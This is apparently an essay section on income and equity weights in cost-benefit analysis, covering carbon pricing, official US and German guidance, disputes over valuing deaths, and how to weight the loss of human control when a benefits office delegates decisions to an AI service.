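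Lang used RICE to compare Negishi weights with equal weights on everyone's well-being. If all countries must have the same carbon price, equal weights raise the 2025 price by about 15 percent. If prices can differ, equal weights raise them in rich countries and lower them in poor ones, and total emissions are 21 percent lower than with Negishi weights. *Utilitarian benchmarks for emissions and pledges promote equity, climate and development* (Budolfson, Anthoff and colleagues, 2021) made a similar comparison in RICE and FUND. Equal weights with different regional prices almost eliminated rich regions' share of future emissions and allowed poor regions to emit more.

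The factor of 8 applies to damage measured in the dollars of a median American, while the 15 percent is the increase in a uniform world price. That price also makes people in poor countries pay to cut emissions, and equal weights on well-being make those payments count for more, just as they do for the damage. Equal weights could therefore lower the price in principle. In RICE they raise it, mainly because of Africa, which has the highest damage from an extra tonne and the fastest population growth. If each region could choose the world price, Africa would choose one more than twice as high as the US would. Lang compares Negishi weights to giving every dollar one vote, and equal weights to giving every person approximately one vote.

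The larger multiplier is relevant to a government that wants to know whether its own citizens should pay to prevent a tonne of emissions, if those citizens have about the reference income. A planner who sets a single price for everyone would greatly exaggerate the effect of weighting by using it.

### Official practice in Germany and the United States

Britain used equity weights early. Its government adopted a weighted social cost of carbon in the early 2000s, with η = 1, according to Del Campo and colleagues. Germany's Umweltbundesamt has recommended equity weighting since 2007. The agency now uses GIVE, and Eser and colleagues give these costs per tonne of carbon dioxide in 2025 euros:

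| Year of emission | No impatience | Impatience of 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | €1,000 | €350 |
| 2030 | €1,050 | €375 |

Both columns include equity weights, but they differ in how much the well-being of later generations counts. At 1 percent, a unit of well-being 30 years from now counts for 74 percent of one today, and one 60 years from now counts for 55 percent. A measure that costs €600 per tonne prevented would therefore pass under the first column and fail under the second. Eser and colleagues recommend that analysts choose one value and check the result with the other.

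The handbook doesn't state a value of η, but its example implies that η is 1. In that example, one euro of damage in a country with an average income of €500 gets ten times the weight of a euro of damage where the average is €5,000. With German income as the reference, the result is the cost of a tonne calculated as if the whole world had Germany's income. Eser and colleagues argue that weights would be unnecessary if polluters promptly compensated the people they harm, but consider such compensation unrealistic between regions and between generations.

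The weighting treats damage inside Germany as if it affected richer and poorer Germans equally, so a flood that ruins uninsured tenants counts the same as one that causes equal monetary damage to wealthy homeowners. For damage abroad, the weight depends on the affected country's average income.

The figures also leave out a great deal of damage, regardless of the weights used. GIVE covers farming, deaths from heat, energy use in buildings and sea-level rise, but omits effects such as conflict, migration and most extreme weather. The Umweltbundesamt expects that including the missing effects would raise its estimates at least tenfold, more than weighting does at η = 1.4.

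The United States came close to a similar policy. In November 2023, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) revised Circular A-4, its instructions to federal agencies on how to analyse regulations. The new version, which suggested the η of 1.4, allowed agencies to weight costs and benefits by income. An agency that used weights had to apply them to all costs and benefits, but it could present the weighted result either as its main finding or beside an unweighted one. OMB let each agency decide whether to use weights and, as Prest and colleagues noted in 2024, gave almost no guidance on how to decide. They also wrote that the US government had never used such weights in a benefit-cost analysis. A month after the revision, the Environmental Protection Agency finalised its unweighted figure of $190.

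On January 31, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), which directed OMB to revoke the 2023 circular and bring back the 2003 version. The order doesn't mention income weights, which were removed along with the rest of the circular, including its lower discount rate of 2 percent, as part of a broader effort to reduce regulation. Under the 2003 version, agencies had usually described a rule's effects on different income groups in words, if they discussed them at all.

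## Objections to weighting by income, and the replies

Most economists who oppose income weights accept that a dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one, but they object to analysts adjusting for that difference when they add up a policy's costs and benefits.

### Direct payments would cost less

W. Kip Viscusi (2024), in *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not ...*, describes a household that earns $25,000 a year and owns a $25,000 house. The 2023 US guidance sets η at 1.4. With a median income of $75,000, this gives the household's losses a weight of 4.66, so the house counts as $116,400. If people on the median income pay, the government could justify spending up to that amount to protect the house from fire or flood.

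Viscusi would rather give the owner cash. An owner who receives $70,700 in place of the house is $45,700 better off, and the people who pay save $45,700 compared with the most expensive protection that the weighted test allows.

The argument also holds in less extreme cases. If protection costs $30,000, a payment of $27,000 is better for both sides. If protection costs less than $25,000, it passes without weights. So whenever a project passes only because of the weights, there is some cash payment that both sides would prefer.

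This is also true of the measure in the two-person example, which costs the richer person $20 and prevents a $10 loss to him and a $5 loss to the poorer person. He could drop the measure, bear his own loss and give her $7. Compared with keeping the measure, he would be $3 better off and she would be $2 better off.

Some legal scholars, including David Weisbach, conclude from such cases that agencies should as a rule stick to specialised tasks, such as controlling pollution, and leave redistribution to taxes and benefits (Weisbach's view is summarised in McKenney, 2023, *Updating Circular A-4*).

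The reply is that unless somebody makes the payment, the poorer person gets neither the $7 nor the protection. Bressler and Heal (2022), in *Valuing Excess Deaths Caused by Climate Change*, trace the problem to the Kaldor-Hicks criterion, the test behind unweighted analysis. A policy passes this test if the people who gain could fully compensate the people who lose and still be better off, even if they never pay. Bressler and Heal cite a 1996 proposal by the economist Kenneth Arrow and others to ask instead whether compensation is likely.

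With carbon, Americans who burn fuel get the energy while people in Niger bear some of the damage decades later, and no authority can tax the first group to compensate the second. Some of the money sent across borders may also be lost on the way. If 90 percent disappeared, as with education aid to Zambia, the richer person would have to send $50 to deliver $5, so the $20 measure would be cheaper.

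The unweighted carbon figure doesn't measure what compensation would cost. Bressler and Heal note that economists usually calculate it in dollars adjusted for purchasing power, which put a higher value on a poor country's losses because prices there are lower. A loss that $5 could compensate at market exchange rates might be counted as $12. Compensation would have to be paid in actual dollars, so a policy's benefits can exceed its costs in adjusted dollars even though it fails the Kaldor-Hicks test, or the reverse.

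The objection that cash would be better is much stronger within a country that has working taxes and benefits. Viscusi adds that paying flood victims more than their houses are worth would encourage them to rebuild in the same place, although the cash payment he proposes would have a similar effect unless owners could collect it only once. Even within a country, an agency that writes flood rules usually can't send people money. If the legislature won't either, rejecting the project because cash would be better leaves the household with nothing. For lost control, the equivalent of cash might be control over something else.

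### The weights express one administration's values

Viscusi calculated what the formula in the 2023 guidance means for households at different incomes, because he doubted that many readers would work it out from a footnote. He also tried lower values of η.

| Household income | Weight at η = 0.6 | Weight at η = 1 | Weight at η = 1.4 (US guidance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.66 |
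| $75,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $400,000 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.096 |
| $1,000,000 | 0.21 | 0.075 | 0.027 |

At η = 1.4, taking a dollar from a household with an income of $1 million a year is worthwhile if a median household receives three cents of it. Viscusi thinks these weights reflect the Biden administration's view of social welfare rather than American society's.

Many of his colleagues agreed that the weights didn't belong in official guidance. Thirteen former presidents of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis and two editors of its journal wrote to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) in August 2023. Their *Letter to OIRA Administrator on Circular A4* (2023), which the GW Regulatory Studies Center published, welcomed most of the new guidance on describing who gains and who loses, but asked OMB to remove the weights. They argued that the profession had no consensus on how to compare one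 person's utility with another's. They also warned that the next administration would replace the guidance if it seemed partisan, and the Trump administration did replace it in 2025.

Viscusi describes the signatories as all the society's past presidents, but one, Glenn Blomquist, did not sign. He explains in *Advice on Guidance Peer Review of Draft Circular A-4 Regulatory Analysis* that he would have signed, but he was still an officer of the society and didn't want the letter to look like its official position.

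The difficulty of comparing people affects the formula itself, because the units of well-being cancel out of an equity weight only if everyone has the same utility function. If a dollar adds twice as much to the well-being of a particular person with an income of $75,000 as it does for most people with that income, the weight on a $25,000 household relative to that person falls from 4.66 to 2.33. Economists can estimate how the value of a dollar changes with one person's income, but Viscusi points out that such estimates provide no common scale for adding up different people's well-being. He also complains that nobody outside OMB can reproduce the figure of 1.4. The office listed six lines of evidence without explaining how it had combined them.

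Giving rich households low weights can also have strange results. Suppose a street has one $50,000 house and one $400,000 house, each owned by a household with an income equal to the house's value, and there is a 1 percent risk of losing both. Protecting the street is worth $4,500 without weights and $1,266 with them, or $633 a house. If both houses were worth $50,000, the weighted benefit would be $882 a house. Viscusi concludes that poorer households could lose protection when richer ones move in. That is right if the cost of protection rises with the number of houses. But if a single wall protects the whole street at a fixed cost, a rich neighbour still adds $384 to the weighted benefit of building it.

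Supporters of weights reply that an analyst can't avoid them, because leaving them out gives everyone a weight of one. McKenney notes that the 2023 guidance therefore called the ordinary method "traditionally weighted". Bressler and Heal show that adding up market dollars amounts to using Negishi weights, which favour rich people's well-being.

The philosopher J. Paul Kelleher, in *The Social Cost of Carbon from Theory to Trump*, argues more generally that any social cost of carbon relies on a value function, a rule that ranks possible futures from best to worst. The social cost is how much worse one more tonne of emissions makes the world by that ranking, expressed in dollars. Two analysts could agree about every future flood, harvest and income and still calculate different costs if they used different value functions. The unweighted figure also relies on a value function, one in which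 moving a dollar from a poor person to a rich one makes the world no worse.

This refutes the claim that unweighted analysis is neutral, but it doesn't show that OMB's staff should choose the weights, or that 1.4 is better than 1 or 0.6. Joseph Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, objects that a weighted total mixes two findings: whether a rule's benefits exceed its costs and whether it helps the right people. A politician who sees only the total can't tell which finding makes a rule look good.

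Publishing both totals would meet much of this concern. Blomquist (2025), in *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4*, collected the views of the nine experts, himself included, who reviewed the draft guidance for OMB. Most opposed using a weighted total as the main estimate, but several accepted one as a supplement. Kenneth Gillingham of Yale strongly supported allowing weights, but only in an accompanying analysis. Christina Romer of Berkeley asked agencies to list costs and benefits by income group before applying any weights, so readers could see what each step added. The final guidance was more permissive than most of the reviewers had advised.

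### Governments don't use the same weights elsewhere

If a government believed that a dollar is worth much more to poor people, we would expect its taxes and spending to reflect that. Viscusi points to President Biden's promise not to raise income taxes on households with less than $400,000 a year. It protected households on $200,000, although his administration's formula gave their dollars a weight of only 0.25. Households on $400,000 had a weight below 0.1, and Viscusi asks why the administration didn't want to tax them far more heavily.

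The mismatch is larger across borders. Germany's official carbon costs imply an η of 1, so a euro lost in a country with a tenth of Germany's income counts as ten euros. By the same reasoning, Germany should keep sending aid to that country as long as more than a tenth of the money arrives. At η = 1.4, a twenty-fifth would be enough. But actual foreign aid implies an η below 1, according to estimates Del Campo and colleagues collected. The economist Arnold Harberger, who signed the letter, wrote in 1978 that using distributional weights consistently would have "quite disturbing" implications for policy.

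Part of the mismatch arises because high taxes can discourage work, so even a government that fully accepted the weights would stop raising taxes well before everyone had the same income. Most national tax systems imply an η between 1 and 2, which is close to the official weights. Governments depart from those weights mainly in how they treat foreigners.

A government might defend that difference by distinguishing between causing harm and failing to help. A country whose emissions flood a farm in Bangladesh has taken something from the farmer, while a country that gives her no aid has not. That is a good reason to count her loss, but not to count it ten times, because the weight depends only on her income and would be the same if an earthquake had destroyed the farm. This defence relies on a principle about responsibility that the formula doesn't contain.

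The inconsistency also doesn't show which policy is mistaken, since the carbon weights may be too high or foreign aid may be too low. The objection is therefore weak against someone who defends the weights on moral grounds. It is stronger against a government that presents them as the public's existing preferences, because the public's representatives vote for budgets that imply different ones.

Viscusi wants policy to follow society's existing preferences. He suggests that agencies report each rule's effects by income group, so that economists can later infer the weights from the decisions governments make. These weights would have more political legitimacy than ones set by a formula. But people with little influence over past decisions probably did badly out of them, and the inferred weights on their losses would then be low. Foreigners, who can't vote in the country making the decision,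 would be the clearest case.

### The data are too thin

Weighting requires agencies to know who receives a rule's benefits and who ends up paying, and they rarely know either. McKenney cites a review of 24 major regulations from the Obama years, none of which had a full numerical breakdown of its effects by group. A later study of 15 rules from the first 18 months of the Biden administration found little improvement.

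Costs are especially hard to trace. Cordes gives the example of a rule requiring producers to cut carbon emissions. The producers pay first, but they may recover the money from workers through lower wages or from customers through higher prices. In the two-person example, an error about who pays could reverse the result.

In *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation*, Fraas, Graham and colleagues (2025) examine these data and modelling problems in the 2023 guidance. They propose that agencies first work with the National Science Foundation to produce model analyses for different types of regulation. Most of them had already advised OMB against weights in *Comment Letter* (Fraas, Graham and colleagues, 2023). They preferred a table of costs and benefits for each group, with a separate assessment of the poorest households where practical.

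Daniel Acland (2025) argues in *Distributional weighting in benefit–cost analysis is practical and effective* that much of this can already be done with existing data. He wrote the report for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, which researches inequality. In 2024 he worked at the US Food and Drug Administration on what he describes as the first weighted analysis to appear in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal.

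Acland accepts that the usual method is biased. Analysts sort people into income bands and give everyone in a band the weight for its midpoint. With a median income of $75,000 and η at 1.4, the midpoint weight for a band from $20,000 to $50,000 is 2.9. But weights rise steeply towards the bottom of the band, so if incomes are spread evenly across it, the average weight is about 3.25. Acland suggests averaging the weights at the two ends of the band, then averaging the result with the midpoint weight. Here that gives 3.5, which is closer but slightly too high.

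Two other biases make poor people's losses count for too much. Income figures often leave out taxes and benefits, so poor households look poorer than they are and rich households look richer. They also ignore household size. Richer American households are larger on average, so each person in them has less to spend than the household's income suggests. Acland and David Greenberg worked out approximate corrections for both.

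The remaining biases arise because people, and the effects of a policy, may be concentrated at one end of a band. Acland proposes replacing the bands with survey records of individual households. The analyst picks a sample that resembles the people a rule affects, adjusts each household's income for taxes, benefits and household size, and gives each household its own weight. The survey seldom records what the rule would cost or save each household, so the analyst has to estimate this from other data in the survey.

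This is a good answer for many rules whose effects stay inside the United States. It also weakens the case for Fraas and colleagues' alternative, because a table of costs and benefits by group requires most of the same data. An agency that can fill in the table can apply weights with very little extra work. Otherwise, the agency can still use the ordinary total, but that total doesn't show whether the rule helps or harms poor people.

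Acland's method is less useful for carbon, because no survey covers the households that today's emissions will harm in 2080. His limits on the weights would also cause problems. He keeps weights between 0.2 and 5 so that the poorest people don't dominate the result. He calls these limits arbitrary, but they leave about 85 percent of American households unaffected. In a global calculation at η = 1.4, however, every country with less than about a third of the reference income would reach the upper limit. If every country loses from warming, the cap would also prevent weights from raising the carbon figure more than fivefold, whereas Prest and colleagues found an increase of nearly eightfold.

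### What a death costs

The most bitter dispute over unequal weights was about deaths. Economists price a risk of death by finding out what people will pay to avoid it, or what employers have to pay them to accept it. Viscusi gives the example of workers who each receive an extra $1,200 a year for a job with a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death. Ten thousand of them receive $12 million a year in total, and on average one of them dies, so the value of a statistical life is $12 million. Poor people can't pay as much for safety, so this method gives lower values in poor countries.

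In 1995 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, was preparing its second major report. One chapter, by the economist David Pearce and colleagues, valued a life at $1.5 million in the richest countries and down to $100,000 in poorer ones. India's environment minister, Kamal Nath, called the calculations "absurd and discriminatory". At a meeting in Geneva that July, delegates from India, China, Brazil, Cuba and other countries vetoed a summary of the work, as the journalist Fred Pearce (1995) reported in *Global row over value of human life*.

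The values mattered for policy as well as for dignity. Aubrey Meyer, a campaigner at the Global Commons Institute in London, said the chapter put the damage from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 1.5 to 2 percent of world output, while preventing it would cost more than 2 percent. Governments could conclude that doing little was cheaper. David Pearce denied that his work justified inaction and refused to revise it, calling the dispute a matter of "scientific correctness versus political correctness".

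He also said that averaging the values of life would barely change the overall result. But the Times Higher Education reported that, according to a new version of the summary, equal values for all lives would have reversed the chapter's conclusion. Both statements can be true if they are based on different common values. Suppose one person dies in a rich country and nine die in poor ones. If the rich country's death is valued at $1.5 million and the others at $100,000 each, the total is $2.4 million. If we give all ten the average value of $240,000, the total is still $2.4 million. If we give all ten the higher value, as the delegates preferred, the total is $15 million.

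According to Bressler and Heal, the final summary implicitly rejected the chapter's approach. David Pearce later helped develop another answer in *The Aggregation of Climate Change Damages* (Fankhauser, Tol and Pearce, 1997), which keeps the unequal amounts that people would pay but multiplies them by equity weights before adding them up. Whether this removes the inequality depends on η.

To see why, suppose that the value of a statistical life is proportional to income, so a country where a life is priced at $100,000 has a fifteenth of the income of one where it is priced at $1.5 million. With the rich country's income as the reference, a death in the poor country counts as follows:

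| η | Equity weight | Weighted cost of a death in the poor country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $100,000 |
| 0.7 | 6.7 | $670,000 |
| 1 | 15 | $1.5 million |
| 1.4 | 44 | $4.4 million |

The weights make the deaths count equally only when η equals the income elasticity of the value of life, which is the percentage by which that value rises when income rises by 1 percent. That elasticity is 1 here, so η must also be 1. Fankhauser and colleagues found that valuing all lives equally is compatible with many reasonable assumptions about welfare, but not all.

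David Pearce said there was no scientific basis for valuing every life at the higher level. At η = 1, the level depends on the reference income, so each death counts as $1.5 million in the rich country's dollars and $100,000 in the poor country's. If the rich country pays to cut emissions and measures the cost in its own ordinary dollars, the higher figure is the right one to compare with that cost.

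Governments usually avoid the problem at home by using one average value for everybody. In its next assessment, the IPCC's *Working Group III* noted that using average values amounts to weighting at η = 1, which it considered broadly consistent with how governments redistribute income. However, Bressler and Heal report the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's argument that a uniform value can harm poor people when they have to pay for their own protection. Suppose that a car safety rule costs each buyer $70 and removes a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. At a uniform value of $11 million per death prevented, the benefit is $110 per buyer, so the rule passes, but a poor buyer who would pay only $50 for the protection is worse off.

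Equity weights don't cause this mistake if the analyst applies them to what the buyer would pay. Her $50 benefit and $70 cost get the same weight, so the rule still fails the cost-benefit test. In Sunstein's view, the case for using people's own valuations is weaker when someone else pays. A person who would pay only $50 for protection has no reason to refuse it when it is free, and climate policy in rich countries mostly offers people in poor countries free protection.

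The 2023 US guidance told agencies not to apply income weights to deaths. Without this exemption, the uniform value of $12 million per death would have become $55.9 million for people with household incomes of $25,000 and $320,000 for those with household incomes of $1 million. OMB explained that a uniform value already has the effect of income weights. This is exactly true only if the income elasticity of the value of life is 1.4, the value OMB used for η.

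Viscusi argues that the income elasticity of the value of a statistical life is much lower than 1.4. Most estimates from the American labour market are between about 0.5 and 0.7. At 0.6, a uniform value of life implies weights with an η of 0.6, but OMB's guidance used 1.4 for a damaged house. Using 1.4 for deaths as well would mean starting from what each income group would pay for safety and then applying the official weights. A death would then count as about $29 million at an income of $25,000 and $3.1 million at $400,000. So either OMB's weights were too steep or the exemption for deaths was unjustified.

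This is a serious problem for the figure of 1.4, but not for weighting in general. At η = 0.6, the exemption would be consistent and the $25,000 house would count as about $48,000. Viscusi himself has long supported a uniform value of life, which Bressler and Heal classify as implicit weighting. He thinks society agrees that lives matter equally, but not that differences in property value should be ignored. He also notes that people can replace property, and that rich people can do so more easily. His position therefore depends on the kind of loss, which a weight based only on income doesn't reflect.

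## Whether a loss of control matters more to people who have little of it

Income weights rely on the falling value of an extra dollar, but control may not behave like money.

Take the benefits office that hands its decisions to an AI service. Suppose a landlords' association, group A, holds 8 units of influence over how the office works, and an equally large group of claimants, group B, holds 2. Each group loses 1 unit. The numbers are purely illustrative, since nobody measures influence on such a scale. How B's loss compares with A's depends on how the value of influence rises with the amount a group holds:

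| How value rises with influence | A's loss | B's loss | B's loss divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| With its square | 15 | 3 | 0.2 |
| In proportion | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| With its square root | 0.183 | 0.414 | 2.3 |
| With its logarithm | 0.134 | 0.693 | 5.2 |
| Only up to a floor of 1.5 units | 0 | 0.5 | Only B's loss counts |

Losses can be compared within a row but not between rows. The first four rows use the utility function from the carbon calculation, with influence in place of income and η equal to −1, 0, 0.5 and 1. In the logarithmic row (η = 1), the equity-weight formula would give B a weight of 4, because A has four times as much influence. The actual ratio of B's loss to A's is 5.2, because the formula is accurate only for small losses and B loses half of its influence.

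Influence has no natural unit as income does, so it is harder to determine how its value changes with the amount a group has. Suppose one analyst counts a group's contacts with officials, another counts the decisions those contacts change, and the number of decisions is the square of the number of contacts. If A goes from 8 contacts to 7 and B goes from 2 to 1, A loses 15 decisions and B loses 3. If the second analyst values every decision equally and the first says that value rises with the square of contacts, their accounts of these losses are equivalent. Anyone who says that A and B each lose "one unit" has therefore already judged what counts as an equal loss.

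### Why the last few units might matter most

People spend their first dollars on food and rent, and those with little influence may use it for equally urgent things, such as getting a stopped benefit restarted.

A loss of control also matters more to people who have little of it because they have fewer spare routes to fall back on. Suppose each unit is a separate way to get a wrong decision corrected, such as a complaints line, a tribunal or a friendly member of parliament, and each works half the time. Losing one of its two routes cuts the share of B's errors that get corrected from 75 percent to 50 percent. A's share falls only from 99.6 percent to 99.2 percent, so B's loss is 64 times as large. If each route works only a fifth of the time, B's loss is 3.8 times A's, because A then needs its extra routes more often. But if every route leads to staff who rely on the same AI service, the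 routes all fail together, and neither group loses much when one of them closes.

The political philosopher Philip Pettit offers a more principled reason to expect this shape. He considers a person dominated when someone else has the power to interfere in her choices at will, even if they never use it. In *Sommario per punti*, a summary of his book *Republicanism*, Pettit (2000) calls freedom from domination an egalitarian good, meaning that the total tends to be largest when people have roughly equal amounts. He requires equality in how intensely people are protected, which depends on how serious, easy and arbitrary the possible interference is, but not in the range of choices protected.

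On this view, a government that maximises freedom from domination will tend to help the most dominated people without giving them any special weight. That fits the rows in which B loses more, but it doesn't determine whether the ratio is 2 or 20. The view also changes what we should count. Suppose B's two units are a legal right to appeal and a kind caseworker who bends the rules. The caseworker could stop being kind tomorrow, so for Pettit she never gave the claimants any freedom from domination, however useful she was. Losing the right to appeal would be much worse than losing her. Pettit (2010) adds in *Liberdade como antipoder*, a translation of a 1996 article, that domination is worse in the more central parts of a person's life. A claimant's say over her rent should then count for more than her say over the design of the form.

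Prioritarians can give B's loss more weight even if each unit of influence adds the same amount of well-being. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* bases this priority on well-being over a whole lifetime, and people whose lives go badly do not always have little influence. A rich foreigner with no vote may have a far better life than an overworked local councillor.

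A control weight avoids that problem if control is itself something a society should share fairly. Schmidt (2013), in *Freedom and its Distribution*, takes this approach to freedom. He rejects the simple rules of maximising the total, giving everyone enough, and giving everyone the same, and prefers a rule that combines maximising with fairness. He also argues that we can't measure a person's freedom just by counting their options, because some options are worth more than others.

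*On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off* describes a range of possible strengths for the priority, from none to absolute with finite weights in between, and assumes that both extremes are implausible. Under absolute priority, sparing B the loss of a hundredth of a unit would justify taking 5 units from A.

A logarithm approaches that extreme when people have almost nothing left. If B later loses its remaining unit, the logarithmic loss is infinite, and no benefit from the AI service could outweigh it. Economists seldom face this problem because nobody can live on nothing for long. But many people have no influence over an institution that governs them, so a logarithmic control weight would need a cap, like the limit of 5 that Acland puts on income weights.

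### The case for counting every loss equally

A claimant and a landlord who each receive an important decision about them without an explanation have the same complaint. The landlord's influence elsewhere doesn't make the missing explanation more acceptable. This is a good argument for giving both the same right to an explanation and an appeal. It is a less persuasive argument that their losses are equal, because the landlord may have a lawyer who can find out the reason anyway.

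The political theorist Frank Lovett also counts people equally. BIEN, a network that promotes basic income, quotes his standard of justice, which is to minimise the expected total of domination, counting each person's domination the same. Weighting domination equally doesn't necessarily support the linear row of the table, because a unit of influence may protect one person from domination much better than another.

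Lovett's definition of domination can produce a very large difference between A and B. Cotton explains in *Lovett's Conception of Non-Domination and Its Implications for Distributive Justice* that a person is dominated only if she is in a social relationship with someone who has arbitrary power and leaving would make her much worse off. Claimants who can't pay the rent without the office are dominated, but landlords who can easily find other tenants don't depend on it, so they aren't dominated whatever they lose.

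Cotton finds a gap in this definition. He imagines a factory that pollutes a neighbouring farm, whose owner can do nothing to change the factory's behaviour. Because the factory's best course doesn't depend on anything the farmer does, the two aren't in a social relationship as Lovett defines it, and the factory doesn't dominate the farmer. Claimants could likewise lose their social relationship with the office if nothing they did made any difference to it, and their domination would then fall to zero. A per-delegation cost that used this measure would reward the office for removing the last of their influence.

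### When influence pays only in bulk

A shareholder with 51 percent of the votes controls a company, while one with 5 percent may control nothing. Where influence works like this, an extra unit of influence is often worth more to people who already have a lot of it. In the first row of the table, value rises with the square of influence, so A loses five times as much value as B.

Under some voting rules, a group can lose votes and gain power. Suppose group A has 8 votes on a committee, group B has 2, and a proposal needs 8 to pass. A can pass anything alone. If each group loses one vote, A has 7 and can't pass anything without B, so B has lost half its votes but gained a veto. If proposals need only a simple majority, A decides everything both before and after the losses. An income weight can be calculated from one person's income, but the value of a vote depends on the voting rule and on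 how many votes everyone else has.

This shape plausibly describes what influence is worth to the people who hold it. If it does, the landlords will fight harder than the claimants to keep their unit. But it is a poor way to judge what is good for everybody, because an analyst who added up value this way would recommend giving all the influence to one group. Ten units are worth 100 in total when A has all of them, 68 when A has 8 and B has 2, and only 50 when the groups share them equally.

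One problem is that some influence is power over other people. Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* distinguishes domination, in which others have illegitimate power over a person, from incapacitation, in which the person loses the ability to build a good life. A third kind of loss, disenfranchisement, occurs when humanity as a whole stops shaping the course of civilisation. Bales notes that a cruel dictator's loss of control over a society is very different from a democracy's. If the landlords used their eighth unit to get troublesome tenants' benefits stopped, its loss is a gain, so the analyst should settle whether a loss is harmful before choosing any weight.

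The more worrying case for B is a threshold it hasn't reached. If the office grants a hearing only to groups with 5 units or more, B's two units achieve nothing, and losing one has no immediate effect. The per-delegation cost would then be lowest when delegation takes influence from people who already have too little to use. But the loss still makes the threshold harder to reach, since B now needs 4 more units instead of 3, and a cost that ignores this will keep B below it.

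### A floor under everyone's control

People who hold a sufficiency view think what matters is whether everyone has enough. If enough is 1.5 units, A's loss doesn't count because A still has 7, but B's does because it leaves B with less than 1.5.

Measuring how far B is below the floor is much safer for people at the bottom than counting how many groups are below it. If the analyst counts groups, B's fall from 2 to 1 counts, but a further fall from 1 to 0 doesn't, so the office has no reason to stop at 1. If the analyst measures the distance below the floor, the first loss counts as half a unit and the second as a whole unit.

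*Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) suggests a test of protection against other people's power that could set the floor. Under this test, people have adequate security when they can look others in the eye and the others' power to interfere gives them no good reason for fear or deference. Pettit applies it to the basic liberties, the choices that people need in order to flourish in their society, such as where to live, whom to associate with and how to run their own affairs. People can pass the test while exposed to some power, for example when others could impose only trivial penalties or when social pressure reliably restrains them.

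A claimant who can find out why her benefit stopped and reach someone able to restart it would probably meet Pettit's floor of adequate security, but one who has to keep a caseworker happy because there is no appeal would not. Pettit also wants security to be equal, so under his theory we can't ignore everything that happens above that floor.

Ignoring losses above the floor would be hard to defend. With a floor at 1.5 units, A's control could fall from 8 to 1.6 without counting, while a fall from 1.6 to 1.4 would count. It is also odd to put a price on falling below the floor. If everyone should have at least 1.5 units, a charge still lets an office push claimants below that level whenever the savings are large enough, while a legal right to appeal doesn't. The floor may therefore work better as a limit on what an office can delegate, with a weighted charge for losses above it.

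### What changes when everyone loses to machines

Influence is valuable partly because other people have less of it. A minister has limited free time, so a group that gets an hour of it takes that hour from someone else. Harry Brighouse and the political theorist Adam Swift define a positional good as one whose value to its owner depends on the owner's place in the distribution (Brighouse 2004, *More on Positional Goods*).

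If we measure place by a group's share of all influence, the result depends on whether we count the share that passes to the AI service or the company behind it:

| | A's share | B's share | AI operator's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the delegation | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| After, counting only A and B | 87.5% | 12.5% | Left out |
| After, if the operator gains both units | 70% | 10% | 20% |

A gains relative to B when both groups lose the same amount of influence. If both instead lost half of their influence, their shares would stay at 80 and 20 percent, and a purely positional measure would record no harm. It would still record none if humanity handed over almost all of its influence, as long as everyone lost the same proportion.

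When we include the operator, that conclusion no longer holds. B's share falls by half and A's by an eighth, the same fractions as their losses in units. This assumes that the operator gains exactly what the groups lose, which is true of seats on a committee of fixed size but not of influence in general. For example, an office that closes its appeals desk may leave nobody, including itself, able to correct an error. Bales examines the related idea that whenever one party gains power, another must lose it.

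Much of the value of control doesn't depend on having more of it than other people. If a claimant can't get her benefit restarted, she is no better off when her landlord can't get an answer either. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people's influence also keeps institutions supplying what they need, and that benefit doesn't depend on relative influence either. Comparisons between people matter most where their interests conflict, as when landlords and claimants want different rules.

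In those conflicts, even someone who doesn't care about equality for its own sake has a reason to favor equal shares of influence, because influence is partly positional. *Priority and Position*, by the philosopher Christopher Freiman, explains that it is enough to care about how well off each person is in absolute terms. If A's extra influence makes B's less effective, more equal shares help B directly. Devon Cass (2023) discusses how philosophers use the same point against people who prefer priority or sufficiency to equality. So when A loses influence in a conflict with B, B may benefit, and A's loss should count for less, unless the influence goes to an AI operator that sides with the landlords.

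### Unequal standing

Relational egalitarians, who include the philosophers Elizabeth Anderson and Niko Kolodny, care mainly about whether people relate to each other as equals. In *Social Equality*, Flanigan explains that social egalitarians, among whom she counts Kolodny and Pettit, support equal shares only where unequal ones would undermine people's equal status.

Kolodny's main concern is subordination, and Pettit describes three forms of it in his reply. A person can be under someone's power, have less power than others over what third parties do, or receive less respect than others for no good reason. Subordination is less objectionable if it is brief, affects only a small part of life or is easy to escape. Kolodny also thinks that only an individual human can be a person's superior, so a claimant can't be subordinate to a company, a state or, presumably, an AI service.

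This means that replacing a human official does not always harm the claimant. A caseworker who can overlook a missed appointment can also refuse to, and claimants may have to flatter her. Cotton quotes Pettit's list of dominated people, which includes a welfare recipient who depends on a counter clerk's whims for her children's meal vouchers. If an AI service applies published rules to everyone, claimants lose their influence over the clerk, but she also no longer has power over them, and some would welcome the change.

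Pettit's theory gives a less reassuring answer because he thinks that organisations can dominate people too. He counts something as an agent if it reliably pursues a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representation of them. One of his examples is a team of lifeguards following fixed plans, which would dominate the bathers if it had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. An AI service might qualify as an agent under this definition, although Pettit also requires a dominating agent to be aware of its power. Even if the service lacks that awareness, the people who run it have it. If the office or its supplier can rewrite the eligibility rules as it likes, claimants who could once plead with a clerk are now subject to an organisation that gives them no such chance.

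None of this translates easily into a weight on one unit of influence, because relational egalitarians object to the relationship between the groups. In the example, A is 6 units ahead of B both before and after the delegation, but the ratio rises from 4:1 to 7:1. If only A lost a unit, the gap would narrow, and a relational egalitarian might welcome it. If both groups lost everything, the gap would close, but few people would call that a good outcome. A penalty for widening the gap could therefore supplement a penalty for lost control, but it couldn't replace one.

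### Losses that lead to other losses

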